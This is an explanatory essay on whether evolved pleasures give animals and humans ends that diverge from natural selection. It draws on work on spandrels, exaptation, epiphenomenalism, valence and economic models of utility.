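# Whether evolved pleasure and pain can yield ends that diverge from those of natural selection

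## What does it mean for a creature's ends to differ from those of natural selection?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common when their bearers leave more descendants than rivals without them. It shaped animals' nervous systems, including their capacity for pleasure and pain. Yet animals, especially humans, sometimes pursue pleasure in ways that leave no descendants. For example, a couple may have sex for pleasure and closeness while using contraception to avoid having a child. If sexual pleasure exists because it led their ancestors to reproduce, the couple seem to be serving an end of their own and defeating an end of natural selection.

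The couple plainly have an end, but it is much less clear whether natural selection has one. Comparing the two means little until we define what "end" means for each.

### Fitness, adaptation and two kinds of explanation

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or of a heritable trait, to later generations, compared with the alternatives. Because it is an expected contribution, luck does not change it. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor may leave more children but was no fitter. A wider measure, which biologists call inclusive fitness, also counts effects on relatives, who carry copies of the same genes, so a person without children does not necessarily have a fitness of zero. Worker honeybees, for instance, eat the eggs that other workers lay. The queen mates with many males, so a worker shares more genes on average with the queen's sons than with the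 sons of other workers. The habit can therefore spread even though the worker gains no offspring by it.

An adaptation is a trait that spread or persisted because it raised fitness in past environments. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, more exactly defines a trait as an adaptation for some effect if it evolved because it was selected for, and was selected for because it caused that effect. Since this definition depends on a trait's history, an adaptation may be harmful today, and a trait may be useful without being an adaptation.

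Motives can be adaptations too. Hagen's *Response to Buller* defends evolutionary psychology against an essay by the philosopher David Buller, who uses sexual jealousy as an example. Buller compares people who feel acute distress at signs that a partner may stray, and who act to prevent it, with people who are indifferent. Other things being equal, the jealous keep their partners more often, and a partner who stays keeps investing in shared offspring. Suppose a jealous man follows his wife to a party. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism or motive at work now, which is that he is distressed and wants to keep her. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured that mechanism, which is that ancestors who felt such distress left more descendants. Both explanations can be true at once. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, draws the same distinction between what a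 trait does for an organism during its lifetime and what it contributed to fitness over evolutionary history.

Confusion arises because people use "in order to" for both a creature's own ends and those of natural selection. Buller points out that when someone goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, a mental representation of getting the ice cream is one of the causes of the trip. When a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother into oestrus, the phrase means only that killing cubs had this effect in the past and so helped ancestral males to reproduce. The lion need not be thinking about oestrus. If the two senses are combined, so that the husband follows his wife in order to keep her, in order to have more descendants, he seems to secretly want descendants. Hagen agrees that this is a mistake but thinks Buller is wrong to find it throughout evolutionary psychology.

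### What "the ends of selection" can stand for

Strictly speaking, natural selection has no ends, because it works without foresight or plan. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that Darwinism rules out a goal for evolution itself but allows for goal-directed behaviour in the organisms that evolve. Unlike natural selection, a plant breeder can have a purpose in mind. In an example from Fodor's *Against Darwinism*, Granny breeds zinnias and selects them for their market value, even if the ones that fetch the best price also have the most elaborate roots, because she intends to sell them.

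"The ends of selection" is shorthand with two meanings. The first is the effect for which selection favoured a particular trait. In this sense, the heart's function is to pump blood. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, on The Brains Blog, explains that hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped well. For jealousy, the selected effect would be keeping a mate. The second meaning is fitness itself, the quantity that selected traits tend to raise.

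These readings can conflict over the same trait. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain variant of the X chromosome produce no sperm carrying a Y chromosome, and far fewer viable sperm overall. Okasha recounts that the trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome at the male's expense. It therefore achieves its selected effect while lowering the fly's fitness. The case of the contracepting couple is ambiguous in a different way. If the selected effect of sexual desire is conception, they prevent it every time. But a couple who space their births may leave at least as many descendants as they otherwise would, in which case their fitness has not suffered.

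Okasha cautiously defends saying that organisms pursue fitness as a goal. Unlike a function, which belongs to a single trait, a goal belongs to a whole organism, so attributing one also implies that the organism's traits evolved because they contributed to one overall result. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. Organisms usually have it because mechanisms such as the fair shuffling of genes into sperm and eggs suppress conflict among their parts. It fails in the fruit fly and in ants infected with a certain liver fluke. An infected ant climbs a blade of grass each evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle.

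According to a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, we cannot presume that selection typically produces adaptations, because the models in which it does so rest on restrictive assumptions. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, accept that goal-based explanations can be brief and can suggest hypotheses, but warn that they can also leave out critical details. They add that goals depend on a time horizon, so one can equally say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey or to produce offspring. In any case, the defence of goal-based explanations concerns ultimate explanation, and Okasha says explicitly that the egg-eating honeybee does not really want anything.

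### Can selection favour one effect over another?

Fodor raised a more radical challenge to the idea of a selected effect. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which are nearly always flies where frogs live, so a frog that targets flies and a frog that targets black dots will catch equally many flies. Fodor argued that selection, being a mindless process, cannot favour one target over the other. He and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini generalised this objection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010).

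Sober reconstructs Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument using hearts, which pump blood and also make thumping noises. Every animal whose heart does one has a heart that does the other. The claim that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping therefore implies something about what would have happened if some hearts had done only one. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that such a claim could be true only if a mind selected with one effect in view, or if there were general laws about which traits selection favours. Selection has no mind, and they deny that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps its bearer depends so heavily on context. They conclude that there is no selection for pumping as opposed to thumping. If they were right, there would be no fact about whether selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to offspring or because of something else that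 regularly went with it.

Sober's reply is that "selection for" describes a cause. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Pumping does this and thumping does not, as an experimenter could show by muffling the noise in some animals and blocking the flow in others. Nor does dependence on context rule out laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of everything else, and there are laws of gravity all the same. (Fodor later denied that the book rejects the distinction between pumping and thumping, and said its thesis was that there can be no theory of selection-for.)

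Experiments can't always show which trait selection favoured. In the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007), the philosopher Tim Lewens imagines dyeing polar bears green. If they fared just as well, that would be evidence that selection had favoured the warmth of their fur and that its whiteness was a by-product. But the experiment could not separate being white from matching the snow, because the bears match the snow by being white. On the same page, Simon Blackburn points out that ptarmigan and mountain hares change colour with the seasons, which suggests that selection favours camouflage, and favours whiteness only when it provides camouflage.

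The causal reply seems sufficient against the general doubt, but it leaves two difficulties that bear directly on pleasure. Sexual desire leads to copulation, then conception, then descendants, and every step contributed to ancestral fitness. Okasha remarks that picking out one of these effects as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. Whether a couple using contraception fulfils or defeats the function of desire depends on whether that function is copulation or conception. Fitness is harder to estimate but does not depend on which effect we call the function, so it is the better standard for judging whether a creature's ends conflict with selection.

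Fodor also asks whether selection favours creatures that really care about their children or creatures that care only about spreading their genotypes. If the two motives produced the same behaviour in every situation that ancestors met, neither led to more offspring, and selection could not have favoured one over the other. A motive can therefore spread even if it would not promote reproduction in circumstances that had not yet arisen.

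### What it takes to have an end

A creature has an end when it represents or values an outcome and adjusts its behaviour to get it. Experiments are needed to tell whether an animal does this. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha discusses, considers a rat that presses a lever for food. The experimenter conditions the rat to find the food unattractive. If the rat then presses less, the food was its goal, and if it does not, the pressing is only a habit. Dickinson adds that the animal must be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward. Okasha finds this too demanding and prefers a vaguer standard, on which the behaviour should be so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without belief-like and desire-like states.

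An animal can seem to plan its route when it is following a simple rule. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, often losing sight of it on the way, and experiments show that they do so by following a rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

Pleasure and pain influence which outcomes an animal values. Valence is the positive or negative character of a mental state. Pleasure, such as the enjoyment of sweetness, has positive valence, and pain has negative valence. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pain from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli that can set off a reflex. A hand jerks back from a hot stove before the burn hurts, and the pain that follows gives the person a reason to stay away from stoves. Researchers disagree about whether valence has to be conscious. Mikhalevich points out that selection may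 have favoured valence, with consciousness arising as a byproduct. The comparison with fitness requires only that valence guide what an animal pursues.

A valenced state can also be the very thing pursued. Someone may eat honey to relieve hunger, or eat it for the taste.

### Three grades of divergence

A creature's ends can diverge from fitness to different degrees. The mildest divergence is a difference of aim, in which the creature pursues something other than its own fitness, whether or not its fitness suffers. For example, a jealous husband wants to keep his wife. If he succeeds and they raise four children, his jealousy has served his fitness well, even though fitness was not what he wanted.

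A conflict in effect exists when pursuing an aim leaves a creature with lower fitness than an available alternative would. Moncoucy and colleagues mention BASE jumping, parachuting from cliffs and buildings, which people do for the experience and which carries risk without apparent survival benefit. Each jump may lower the jumper's expected number of descendants, even if the jumper never thinks about descendants. The researchers concede, however, that daring might impress potential mates, and if it attracted enough of them to offset the risk, there would be no conflict. Damage to health is also not enough to show a conflict, because an illness that begins after the children have grown up may reduce fitness very little.

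In a knowing conflict, the creature understands that its aim conflicts with reproduction and pursues that aim anyway. A couple who decide never to have children and use contraception throughout their fertile years are in such a conflict, though a couple who use it for two years before starting a family may not be.

Buller also cites a case from Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's *Homicide* (1988). Among the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, a taboo forbade a woman to have sex from the discovery of pregnancy until she had weaned the child, and some young couples reportedly killed their infants to resume sex sooner. Daly and Wilson thought this inconsistent with evolutionary theory. Buller replies that it looks paradoxical only to someone who assumes that people want sex as a means to children. Hagen objects that parents also have an evolved desire to care for their young, and that one would expect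 this desire to win. The objection is fair, because showing that people want sex for its own sake does not explain why that desire prevailed over another that selection had also favoured.

Almost no creature aims to maximize its own fitness. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that no organism has direct access to its own fitness, which depends on such things as the size of the next generation's gene pool. Hagen goes further and holds that nobody can compute current fitness without time travel. That seems too strong if fitness is an expected value, because people can estimate expected values. A person who has read some biology could set out to leave as many descendants as possible, but very few do. The psychologist David Buss asked why, if men aimed to maximize fitness, they were not all lining up to donate to sperm banks. Other animals show no sign of representing fitness.

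We therefore say very little when we say that a rat or a person wants something other than fitness. The claims that need evidence are those of conflict in effect and knowing conflict. Neither kind of conflict depends on how the pleasure arose. A pleasure that selection favoured for its effects can lead people into knowing conflict, and a pleasure that arose as a byproduct (a spandrel) can happen to raise the fitness of those who pursue it.

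## What is a spandrel, and is pleasure one?

Some of the pleasures that people pursue may be byproducts, or spandrels. Natural selection would never have favoured such a pleasure itself, only another trait that brought the pleasure with it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin brought the word "spandrel" from architecture into biology in a polemic against how their colleagues explained traits.

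### The argument from San Marco

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with the great dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who mounts a dome on rounded arches gets these spaces. Each of the four spandrels under the dome holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher to represent one of the four biblical rivers. The mosaicists used spaces that were already there, but the figures fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

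Gould and Lewontin accuse evolutionary biologists of reasoning like that visitor. Such biologists divide an organism into separate traits and explain each one as the best design for some task. If a trait is not the best possible, they attribute this to a trade-off with another trait, which selection also designed. Gould and Lewontin call this the Panglossian paradigm, after Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes we have noses so that we can wear spectacles.

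Gould and Lewontin's main complaint is that biologists accept adaptive explanations without testing them against rivals. For example, David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked both the dummy and their mates. The next two times, their aggression towards the dummy declined steadily and they almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery while another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the males may have recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after laying. When another team tried a similar experiment on a related species, no male attacked his mate at any stage. The team then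 proposed that replacement females were scarce in that species, which would make both results consistent with evolutionary theory.

Gould and Lewontin accept that selection is the most important cause of evolution, but they list five alternatives to explaining a trait as a direct adaptation. One is chance, since even a favourable new mutation usually disappears. If it gives its bearers an advantage of *s*, its probability of becoming established is about 2*s*, so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage vanishes about 98 times in 100. Another is correlation, where a trait changes because selection acts on a different one. In mice, selection on body size alone also changes brain weight, which rises roughly as body weight to the power 0.35. Doubling the body's weight therefore makes the brain about 27 per cent heavier.

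Selection can also spread a trait without improving adaptation, and a trait can suit its surroundings without having been selected. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread, but if food is limited, the extra young die and the population is no better adapted than before. Corals can grow into shapes that suit the local current because the current moulds them. A fourth possibility is that related animals solve the same problem in different ways, none better than the others. West Indian land snails, for example, have different ways of growing thick white shells on windy coasts. Lastly, an organism may use a part that it has for some other reason. Gould and Lewontin remark that if blushing turns out to help people attract mates, that will not explain why blood is red.

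A pleasure that began as a spandrel would have arisen as a by-product, as the mice's heavier brains did. If it later became useful, that usefulness would not explain why it first arose, just as blushing does not explain why blood is red.

### Exaptation

"Adaptation" had come to mean both a feature that works well and the process that produces it. Gould remarks in *The Pattern of Life's History* that strict Darwinians see no problem with this, because they think no other process could produce such a feature. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) introduced the word "exaptations" for useful features that selection did not build for their present role. Some exaptations began as adaptations for something else. On a common account, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds fly. Other exaptations began as byproducts with no function.

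Darwin had described a case of the latter kind. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, which helps the head pass through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to escape from an egg, have unfused skulls too. Darwin inferred that the gaps between the bones come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals took advantage of them.

Gould and Vrba's most striking example is the spotted hyena. The female's clitoris is as large as the male's penis, and hyenas returning to their clan greet one another by sniffing and licking these organs. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the female's organ had evolved for the greeting. Gould and Vrba suggest that selection favoured large, dominant females, and that the high levels of male-typical hormones that made them so also enlarged the clitoris. Male and female spotted hyenas do have similar levels of these hormones.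 In two related species, the females have much lower levels than the males, are not dominant and have no enlarged clitoris. Gould and Vrba admit that selection could instead have favoured the organ for the greeting and produced large females as a side effect.

An exaptation, in Gould and Vrba's sense, must raise fitness now. Contraceptive sex is a new use of an old desire, but it is an exaptation only if it also raises fitness. It might do so if sex keeps a couple together long enough to raise children. For a couple who never have children it probably does not, so the term probably does not apply.

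### What the critics replied

In *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995), the biologist David Queller answers Gould and Lewontin with a parody of their style. He concedes that biologists in the 1970s rushed out adaptive hypotheses about social behaviour, sometimes with little evidence. But he holds that what Gould and Lewontin dismiss as stories are ordinary hypotheses, which take time to test. He adds that in many papers citing the spandrels argument, researchers consider a non-adaptive explanation, show why it fails in their case and settle on an adaptive one. The bluebird research partly supports him. A second team tested the adultery hypothesis, reported that it failed in the species they studied, and replaced it with another adaptive explanation.

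In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that builders can fill the corners beneath a dome in several ways, and that those of St Mark's chose smooth curved surfaces because these suit mosaics. If he is right, the famous spandrels are not byproducts. This does not refute the biological argument, but it shows that calling something a byproduct depends on a claim about the alternatives. The builders had to put something in the corners, but could have chosen another shape. Similarly, a nervous system of a certain kind might unavoidably have some response to music, but that would not explain why the response is so pleasant.

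In October 1997 The New York Review of Books printed an exchange between Gould and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Gould had suggested that selection made the human brain big and that most of our mental abilities may be spandrels of its complexity. Pinker asked who or what puts a spandrel to use. A snail's shell, for instance, is a tube wound around an axis, which leaves a space in the middle where a few species brood their eggs. These snails can use the space because selection altered their bodies and nervous systems, not because they are cleverer than other snails. Pinker concluded that it is a mistake to treat spandrels as an alternative to selection.

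Gould granted that selection usually determines how an organism is built and that it can modify a spandrel for later use. But he argued that neither point makes the spandrel itself an adaptation, since thousands of snail species have the same space and do nothing with it. Gould seems right. Pinker's point still limits what we can infer from the word "spandrel", because a byproduct has to be a byproduct of something, and in biology that is usually a structure that selection built.

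The two also disagreed less than their tone suggests. Pinker noted that many in his field regard art, music, religion, science and dreams as spandrels. He also accepted that humans, unlike snails, can find uses for their spandrels within a lifetime, as when we rest glasses on our noses. Once people are clever enough, they can do this without further selection. Contraception is the same kind of invention, although it puts to new use a desire that selection probably favoured.

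### Three things "pleasure is a byproduct" can mean

Someone who calls pleasure a byproduct may mean that felt experience itself is a byproduct, because selection favoured certain brain processes and feeling came with them. They may mean only that a particular pleasure is a byproduct, as many believe of the enjoyment of music and some biologists believe of women's orgasm. Or they may mean that selection favoured a pleasure and people later found a use for it that selection had not favoured. Any of these claims could be true without the others. The philosopher Jonathan Tsou, for example, discusses how some kinds of feeling might be adaptations while others are exaptations or spandrels.

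Most sex without reproduction is a new use of an adapted pleasure. It is implausible that sexual pleasure in general is just a byproduct, because animals that enjoyed mating had a motive to mate, and before contraception mating often led to offspring. A couple who use the pill can feel the same pleasure as a couple who want a baby, but the pill prevents conception. If felt experience as such were a byproduct, that would be equally true of toothache, hunger and the pleasure of a couple trying to conceive, so it could not explain what is special about sex with contraception.

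"Byproduct" is a loose word for such a use, because a spandrel is a trait and the couple, who have an old desire and a new technology, have no new trait.

### James's argument that feelings must do something

The claim that felt experience itself is a byproduct is closely related to epiphenomenalism, the view that brain events cause feelings but feelings have no physical effects. On this view, pain never causes anyone to pull a hand away from a fire. The biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work.

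In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James objected to the view that feelings have no effect on behaviour. He noted that pleasures mostly go with what benefits us and pains with what harms us. Suffocation, hunger, burns and wounds are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Selection can explain this match if feelings affect behaviour. In James's example, an animal that enjoyed suffocation would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes. But if feelings do nothing, an animal that enjoyed being burned would behave exactly like one that hated it. Selection could not favour either over the other, and the match would be a coincidence.

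James admits many exceptions, but says they concern experiences that are "either not vital or not universal". One is drunkenness, which many people enjoy although it harms them. He repeats the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or be able to drink it safely. The exceptions therefore arise where selection has had little opportunity to act, and they show that James's argument does not imply that every pleasure is good for us.

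Could the match itself be a spandrel? Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, shows that James had tests for recognising byproducts. James thought that a morbid fear of heights was a byproduct, because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good to a species so well built for climbing. He thought the same of seasickness and the love of music. The pains and pleasures of basic bodily processes are different, since nearly everyone has them and they seem well designed.

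Klein strengthens the point with two signs of adaptation that biologists still use, complexity and precision. Birds have an intricate structure called the pecten in front of the retina, and biologists considered it an adaptation long before they could explain well what it does, because only selection seems able to produce such complexity. Our pains are also complex, since they are varied and keep a stable order, so that in any culture a gallstone hurts more than chapped lips. Pains and urges are precise too, because worse injuries generally hurt more and particular needs bring particular urges, such as a craving for salt when the blood is low in sodium. Klein includes the urge for sexual gratification among these examples, so by his standards sexual desire looks like an adaptation while the love of music does not.

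Epiphenomenalists reply that selection could have produced all this by acting on the brain alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) explains their view that a single brain event can cause both a feeling and the next brain event, which eventually leads to behaviour. The feeling then regularly precedes the behaviour without causing it, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm. If the brain event helps the animal survive, selection will favour it, and the feeling will come too. The philosopher Frank Jackson, cited in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, compares this to polar bears' coats. Selection favoured warm coats, which happen to be heavy, but it did not favour their heaviness.

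Klein thinks there is more to explain than this kind of reply allows. One feeling might accompany one brain state by accident, but a whole system of feelings so finely matched to benefit and harm is unlikely to arise that way. The epiphenomenalist, however, can explain the match without appealing to accident. Suppose fixed laws connect each kind of brain state to a feeling, so that stronger alarm signals in the brain always produce worse pain. Selection would make a broken leg set off a stronger alarm than a plucked hair, so the broken leg would hurt more.

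This does not explain why, under these laws, the brain states that make an animal withdraw feel bad and those that make it persist feel good. The epiphenomenalist can answer that "pleasure" refers to whatever conscious effect the brain's reward system has, and that the reward system is the set of events that make an animal continue or repeat what it was doing. This definition guarantees that the word "pleasure" applies to the reward system's effect, but it does not seem to explain why that effect feels good.

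James's side has a similar problem. William Robinson's *James's Evolutionary Argument* discusses Joseph Corabi's objection that even if feelings do cause behaviour, selection does not explain why pleasure causes approach and pain causes avoidance. If the laws linking feelings to behaviour had been reversed, selection could have built animals that fled from fire because it felt delightful. One response, from Hedda Hassel Mørch, is that pleasure and pain have powers of their own, so pain by its nature makes creatures avoid it. Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James against Robinson and others.

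James's argument makes it hard to believe that feelings match benefits by pure luck. It is less successful in showing that the feelings themselves cause behavior, because selection on brain states would produce the same match if those states determine the feelings. The couple using contraception would have the same number of children either way, because even if their pleasure has no effects, the brain states that produce it still lead them to seek sex and not conception.

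### Valence and consciousness: one trait or two?

Feeling could be a byproduct even if positive and negative valence are adaptations. Many evolutionary accounts of consciousness start from the usefulness of valence, which lets an animal compare options as different as feeding and fleeing on a single scale. Mikhalevich points out that this does not show that consciousness is useful. Selection for valence would make consciousness an adaptation only if the two belong to the same trait.

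Whether pleasure is a spandrel depends partly on what counts as one trait. Mikhalevich adopts, for the sake of argument, a definition on which features belong to one trait if selection favoured them for the same function, as it favoured the parts of an eye for vision. The answer also depends on what valence is, and philosophers have three main accounts of that.

On the hedonic account, valence is a felt quality, the goodness or badness of the experience itself. Valence would then always be conscious, since a felt quality must be felt by someone. On the imperative account, valence is a kind of command, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes as roughly "get more of this!" or "less of this!", where "this" is the experience. Peter Carruthers argues that the imperative account leads back to the hedonic one. If he is right, valence is always conscious on the imperative account too. Carruthers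 defends the evaluative account, on which valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, in degrees, much as perception represents how large a thing is. A brain can represent many things unconsciously, so on this account there could be valence without feeling.

The accounts have different implications for simple animals. Some gastropods, the group that includes slugs and snails, have a nerve circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive and helps them learn from it. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings. The evaluative account allows for this, but if the hedonic account is right and the labels are real valence, the animals feel something. Evidence from humans doesn't settle whether valence can be unconscious either. People's moods can influence their judgement without their noticing, but someone can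 have a feeling without recognising it.

Even if valence is always conscious, consciousness might not be an adaptation. Mikhalevich asks us to imagine that, through some quirk of development, all feathers were blue. A bird with feathers of another colour would fly just as well, so selection for flight would not have favoured the blueness. Consciousness could accompany valence in the same way. To rule this out, a defender of the hedonic or imperative account has to show that valence works better because animals feel it.

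On the evaluative account, if valence simply causes consciousness, consciousness looks like a byproduct. But it might have begun as a byproduct and later helped animals make complicated decisions, which would make it an exaptation. Valence and consciousness could then have come to serve a single function. Mikhalevich leaves the question open, which seems right given how little anyone knows about which animals have valence and which of those are conscious.

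The three accounts also bear on what a pleasure aims at. If pleasure is a command to get more of the experience, as Birch proposes, a couple who have sex for pleasure obey it fully whether or not they conceive. On the hedonic account, the experience is good in itself, which gives them a reason to seek it whatever its effect on their fitness. On Carruthers's evaluative account, valence reliably carries information about adaptive value. If so, the pleasure of sex with contraception may overstate the value of what the couple are doing, much as a straight stick looks bent in water. But even on this account it would be wrong to say that they secretly want descendants, because a person's state can carry information about fitness even if the person has no idea what fitness is.

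### Origin and effect

Whether a pleasure arose as a byproduct is a separate question from whether pursuing it now conflicts with fitness, and the two questions need different evidence. Biologists can investigate a pleasure's origin by comparing species, as with the hyenas, or by finding out which traits develop together. To establish a conflict with fitness, they have to compare expected numbers of descendants.

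Gould and Vrba's definitions can blur this distinction because they reserve "adaptation" for features that still promote fitness. If sexual desire began to lower fitness in a population with reliable contraception, they would no longer call it an adaptation, although its history would be the same. Sober's definition avoids this problem because it depends only on history. Under his definition, sexual desire remains an adaptation whether or not it now lowers fitness.

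An adapted pleasure can lower fitness, as sexual pleasure may do for a couple who use contraception and would otherwise have had children. A byproduct can be harmless. If James was right that the love of music is an incidental peculiarity of the nervous system, selection never favoured it, but an evening at a concert does not usually change how many descendants someone has. Byproducts can also do harm, as James believed the fear of heights does, or become useful, as the female hyena's anatomy may have done.

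## Why would selection make creatures want pleasure instead of offspring?

If the pleasures of food and sex are adaptations, as they seem to be, selection favoured them because they led to descendants. That makes it puzzling that so few creatures simply want descendants. An animal that ate and mated only as a means to having descendants would not waste time on sweet things that fail to nourish it. One might expect such animals to have replaced the ones that merely liked sweet things.

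### Adaptation-executers

In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed thinking of organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An organism inherits mechanisms that raised its ancestors' fitness, such as a liking for sweetness, and keeps running them whether or not they raise its own fitness. Tooby and Cosmides doubted that any computing system could have the goal of leaving as many offspring as possible, partly because the effects of an action on later generations appear too late for the actor to learn from them.

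The anthropologist Donald Symons reached a similar conclusion from the variety of animals' problems. An animal has to find food, choose a mate and avoid predators, rather than solve a general problem of reproducing, and a method that works for one of these tasks is useless for the others. Symons thought an all-purpose mental mechanism was as unlikely as an organ that both pumps blood and digests food. On this view, people have hunger, lust and fear, but no overarching desire for reproductive success from which these derive.

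Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, later brought the thesis to a wide audience. He argued that human taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce and have not changed now that both are cheap. He also used the example of a screwdriver. Its designer meant it to drive screws, but that purpose existed only in the designer's mind, so the screwdriver does not change shape to fit the wrong kind of screw.

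People do not rate food by how many descendants it will bring them, and a diet drink tastes sweet even to someone who knows that it contains no sugar. In this they differ from a chess program, which rates each position by how likely it is to lead to a win and so rejects an attractive move once its search shows that the move loses. This difference counts against the objection that animals maximise fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess program plays to win by executing instructions, and that the thesis merely contrasts proximate with ultimate explanation.

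Tooby and Cosmides went too far, though, if they meant that no system could pursue fitness. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) gave simulated creatures a reward that tracks the survival and copying of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple worlds, these creatures became better at surviving and reproducing than those produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. The researchers could do this only because they controlled the simulation and could supply the reward from outside. Real animals have no direct access to their own fitness.

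### The information argument

Economists have explained why a taste for food can serve an animal better than a desire for offspring. For thousands of generations, animals that liked food left more descendants than animals that did not. An inherited liking for food therefore reflects the fact that eating helps an animal leave descendants, which no individual could discover in time to use. The liking cannot reflect where food is at a given moment, but the animal can see that for itself. An animal that likes food and can see it uses both pieces of information.

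Suppose an animal comes to a fork and has time to take only one path. The food is on the left with probability 0.6, and otherwise on the right. An animal that eats has 2 offspring on average, and one that doesn't has 1.

An animal with an inherited habit of always going left finds food six times in ten. If it has 2 offspring when it eats and 1 when it doesn't, it averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. An animal that wants only offspring, but doesn't know that food affects how many it has, has no reason to walk towards food even when it sees it. If it chooses at random, it averages 1.5, which is worse than always going left. An animal that has no interest in offspring but likes sweet things will always eat, and average 2, if the food is always sweet and the animal can see where it is.

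But sweetness is only a proxy. Suppose the sweet item is empty in a proportion *e* of cases, and the real food, which is not sweet, lies on the other path. The animal that likes sweetness then averages 2(1 − *e*) + *e* = 2 − *e*.

| Average offspring of an animal that... | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes to whatever is sweet | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| always goes left | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
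| wants offspring but chooses at random | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| avoids whatever is sweet | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The liking for sweetness beats the fixed habit as long as *e* is below 0.4. A proxy can therefore spread without being perfect, provided it works better than the alternatives that arise. If *e* then rises to 0.8, perhaps because a new plant has invaded, the same liking in the same animal yields only 1.2. This is called mismatch, a change of environment that breaks the old link between a proxy and fitness.

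The animal had a difference of aim all along, since it never wanted offspring. Once *e* passes 0.4, there is also a conflict in effect, because the animal would have more descendants if it always went left. Selection would eventually favour animals that avoid sweetness, but until they appear and spread, the population will continue to enjoy something that harms it. Contraception similarly breaks the link between sex and conception, but the people who use it usually know this.

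An animal that wanted offspring, knew that food led to them and could tell real food from empty food would average 2 whatever the value of *e*. Wanting only offspring would serve this animal as well as any taste would, and better than a taste for sweetness whenever some sweet items were empty. But the animal would need to know a great deal.

### How strong should a liking be?

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, prove a more general version of this argument. In their model an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a meal in a dangerous place. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, but it has only a rough estimate, *d*, of *p* − *q*. It values surviving to reproduce at 1 and failing to at 0, and it gets an extra utility *y* from the eating itself, so it eats whenever *y* + *d* is greater than 0. A positive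 *y* means that the animal likes food, rather than eating purely as a means to reproduction as it would if *y* were 0.

The best value of *y* depends on the animal's mistakes. The animal is exactly undecided when *d* equals −*y*, and its fitness is highest if, on average, eating actually makes no difference to its chances on those occasions. So a *y* of 0 is best only if the animal is right, on average, when it judges eating and abstaining to be equally good. An animal that fully understands the world meets this condition, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that such an animal does strictly better if it wants only descendants than if it also values food or sex.

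In one example, the animal knows *p* exactly, and *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. *q* is always 1/3, but the animal has only a useless hunch about it, which is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a liking for food, the animal eats whenever *p* exceeds its hunch, and it succeeds half the time. The best liking is *y* = 1/3, which raises its success rate to about 52.5 per cent. An animal that knew the true *q* would reach 55.6 per cent with no liking for food, so the liking makes up for only part of the animal's ignorance.

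The strength of a pleasure therefore need not match the value of what it leads to. If an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it does not also need to enjoy courtship. Where an animal's judgement is almost worthless, the urge should be nearly irresistible. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can delay for only a few seconds and rarely have a good reason to delay. They also observe that mutations can easily strengthen or weaken a sexual urge. It would be far harder for mutations to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and that the chance varies with the partner's age and health.

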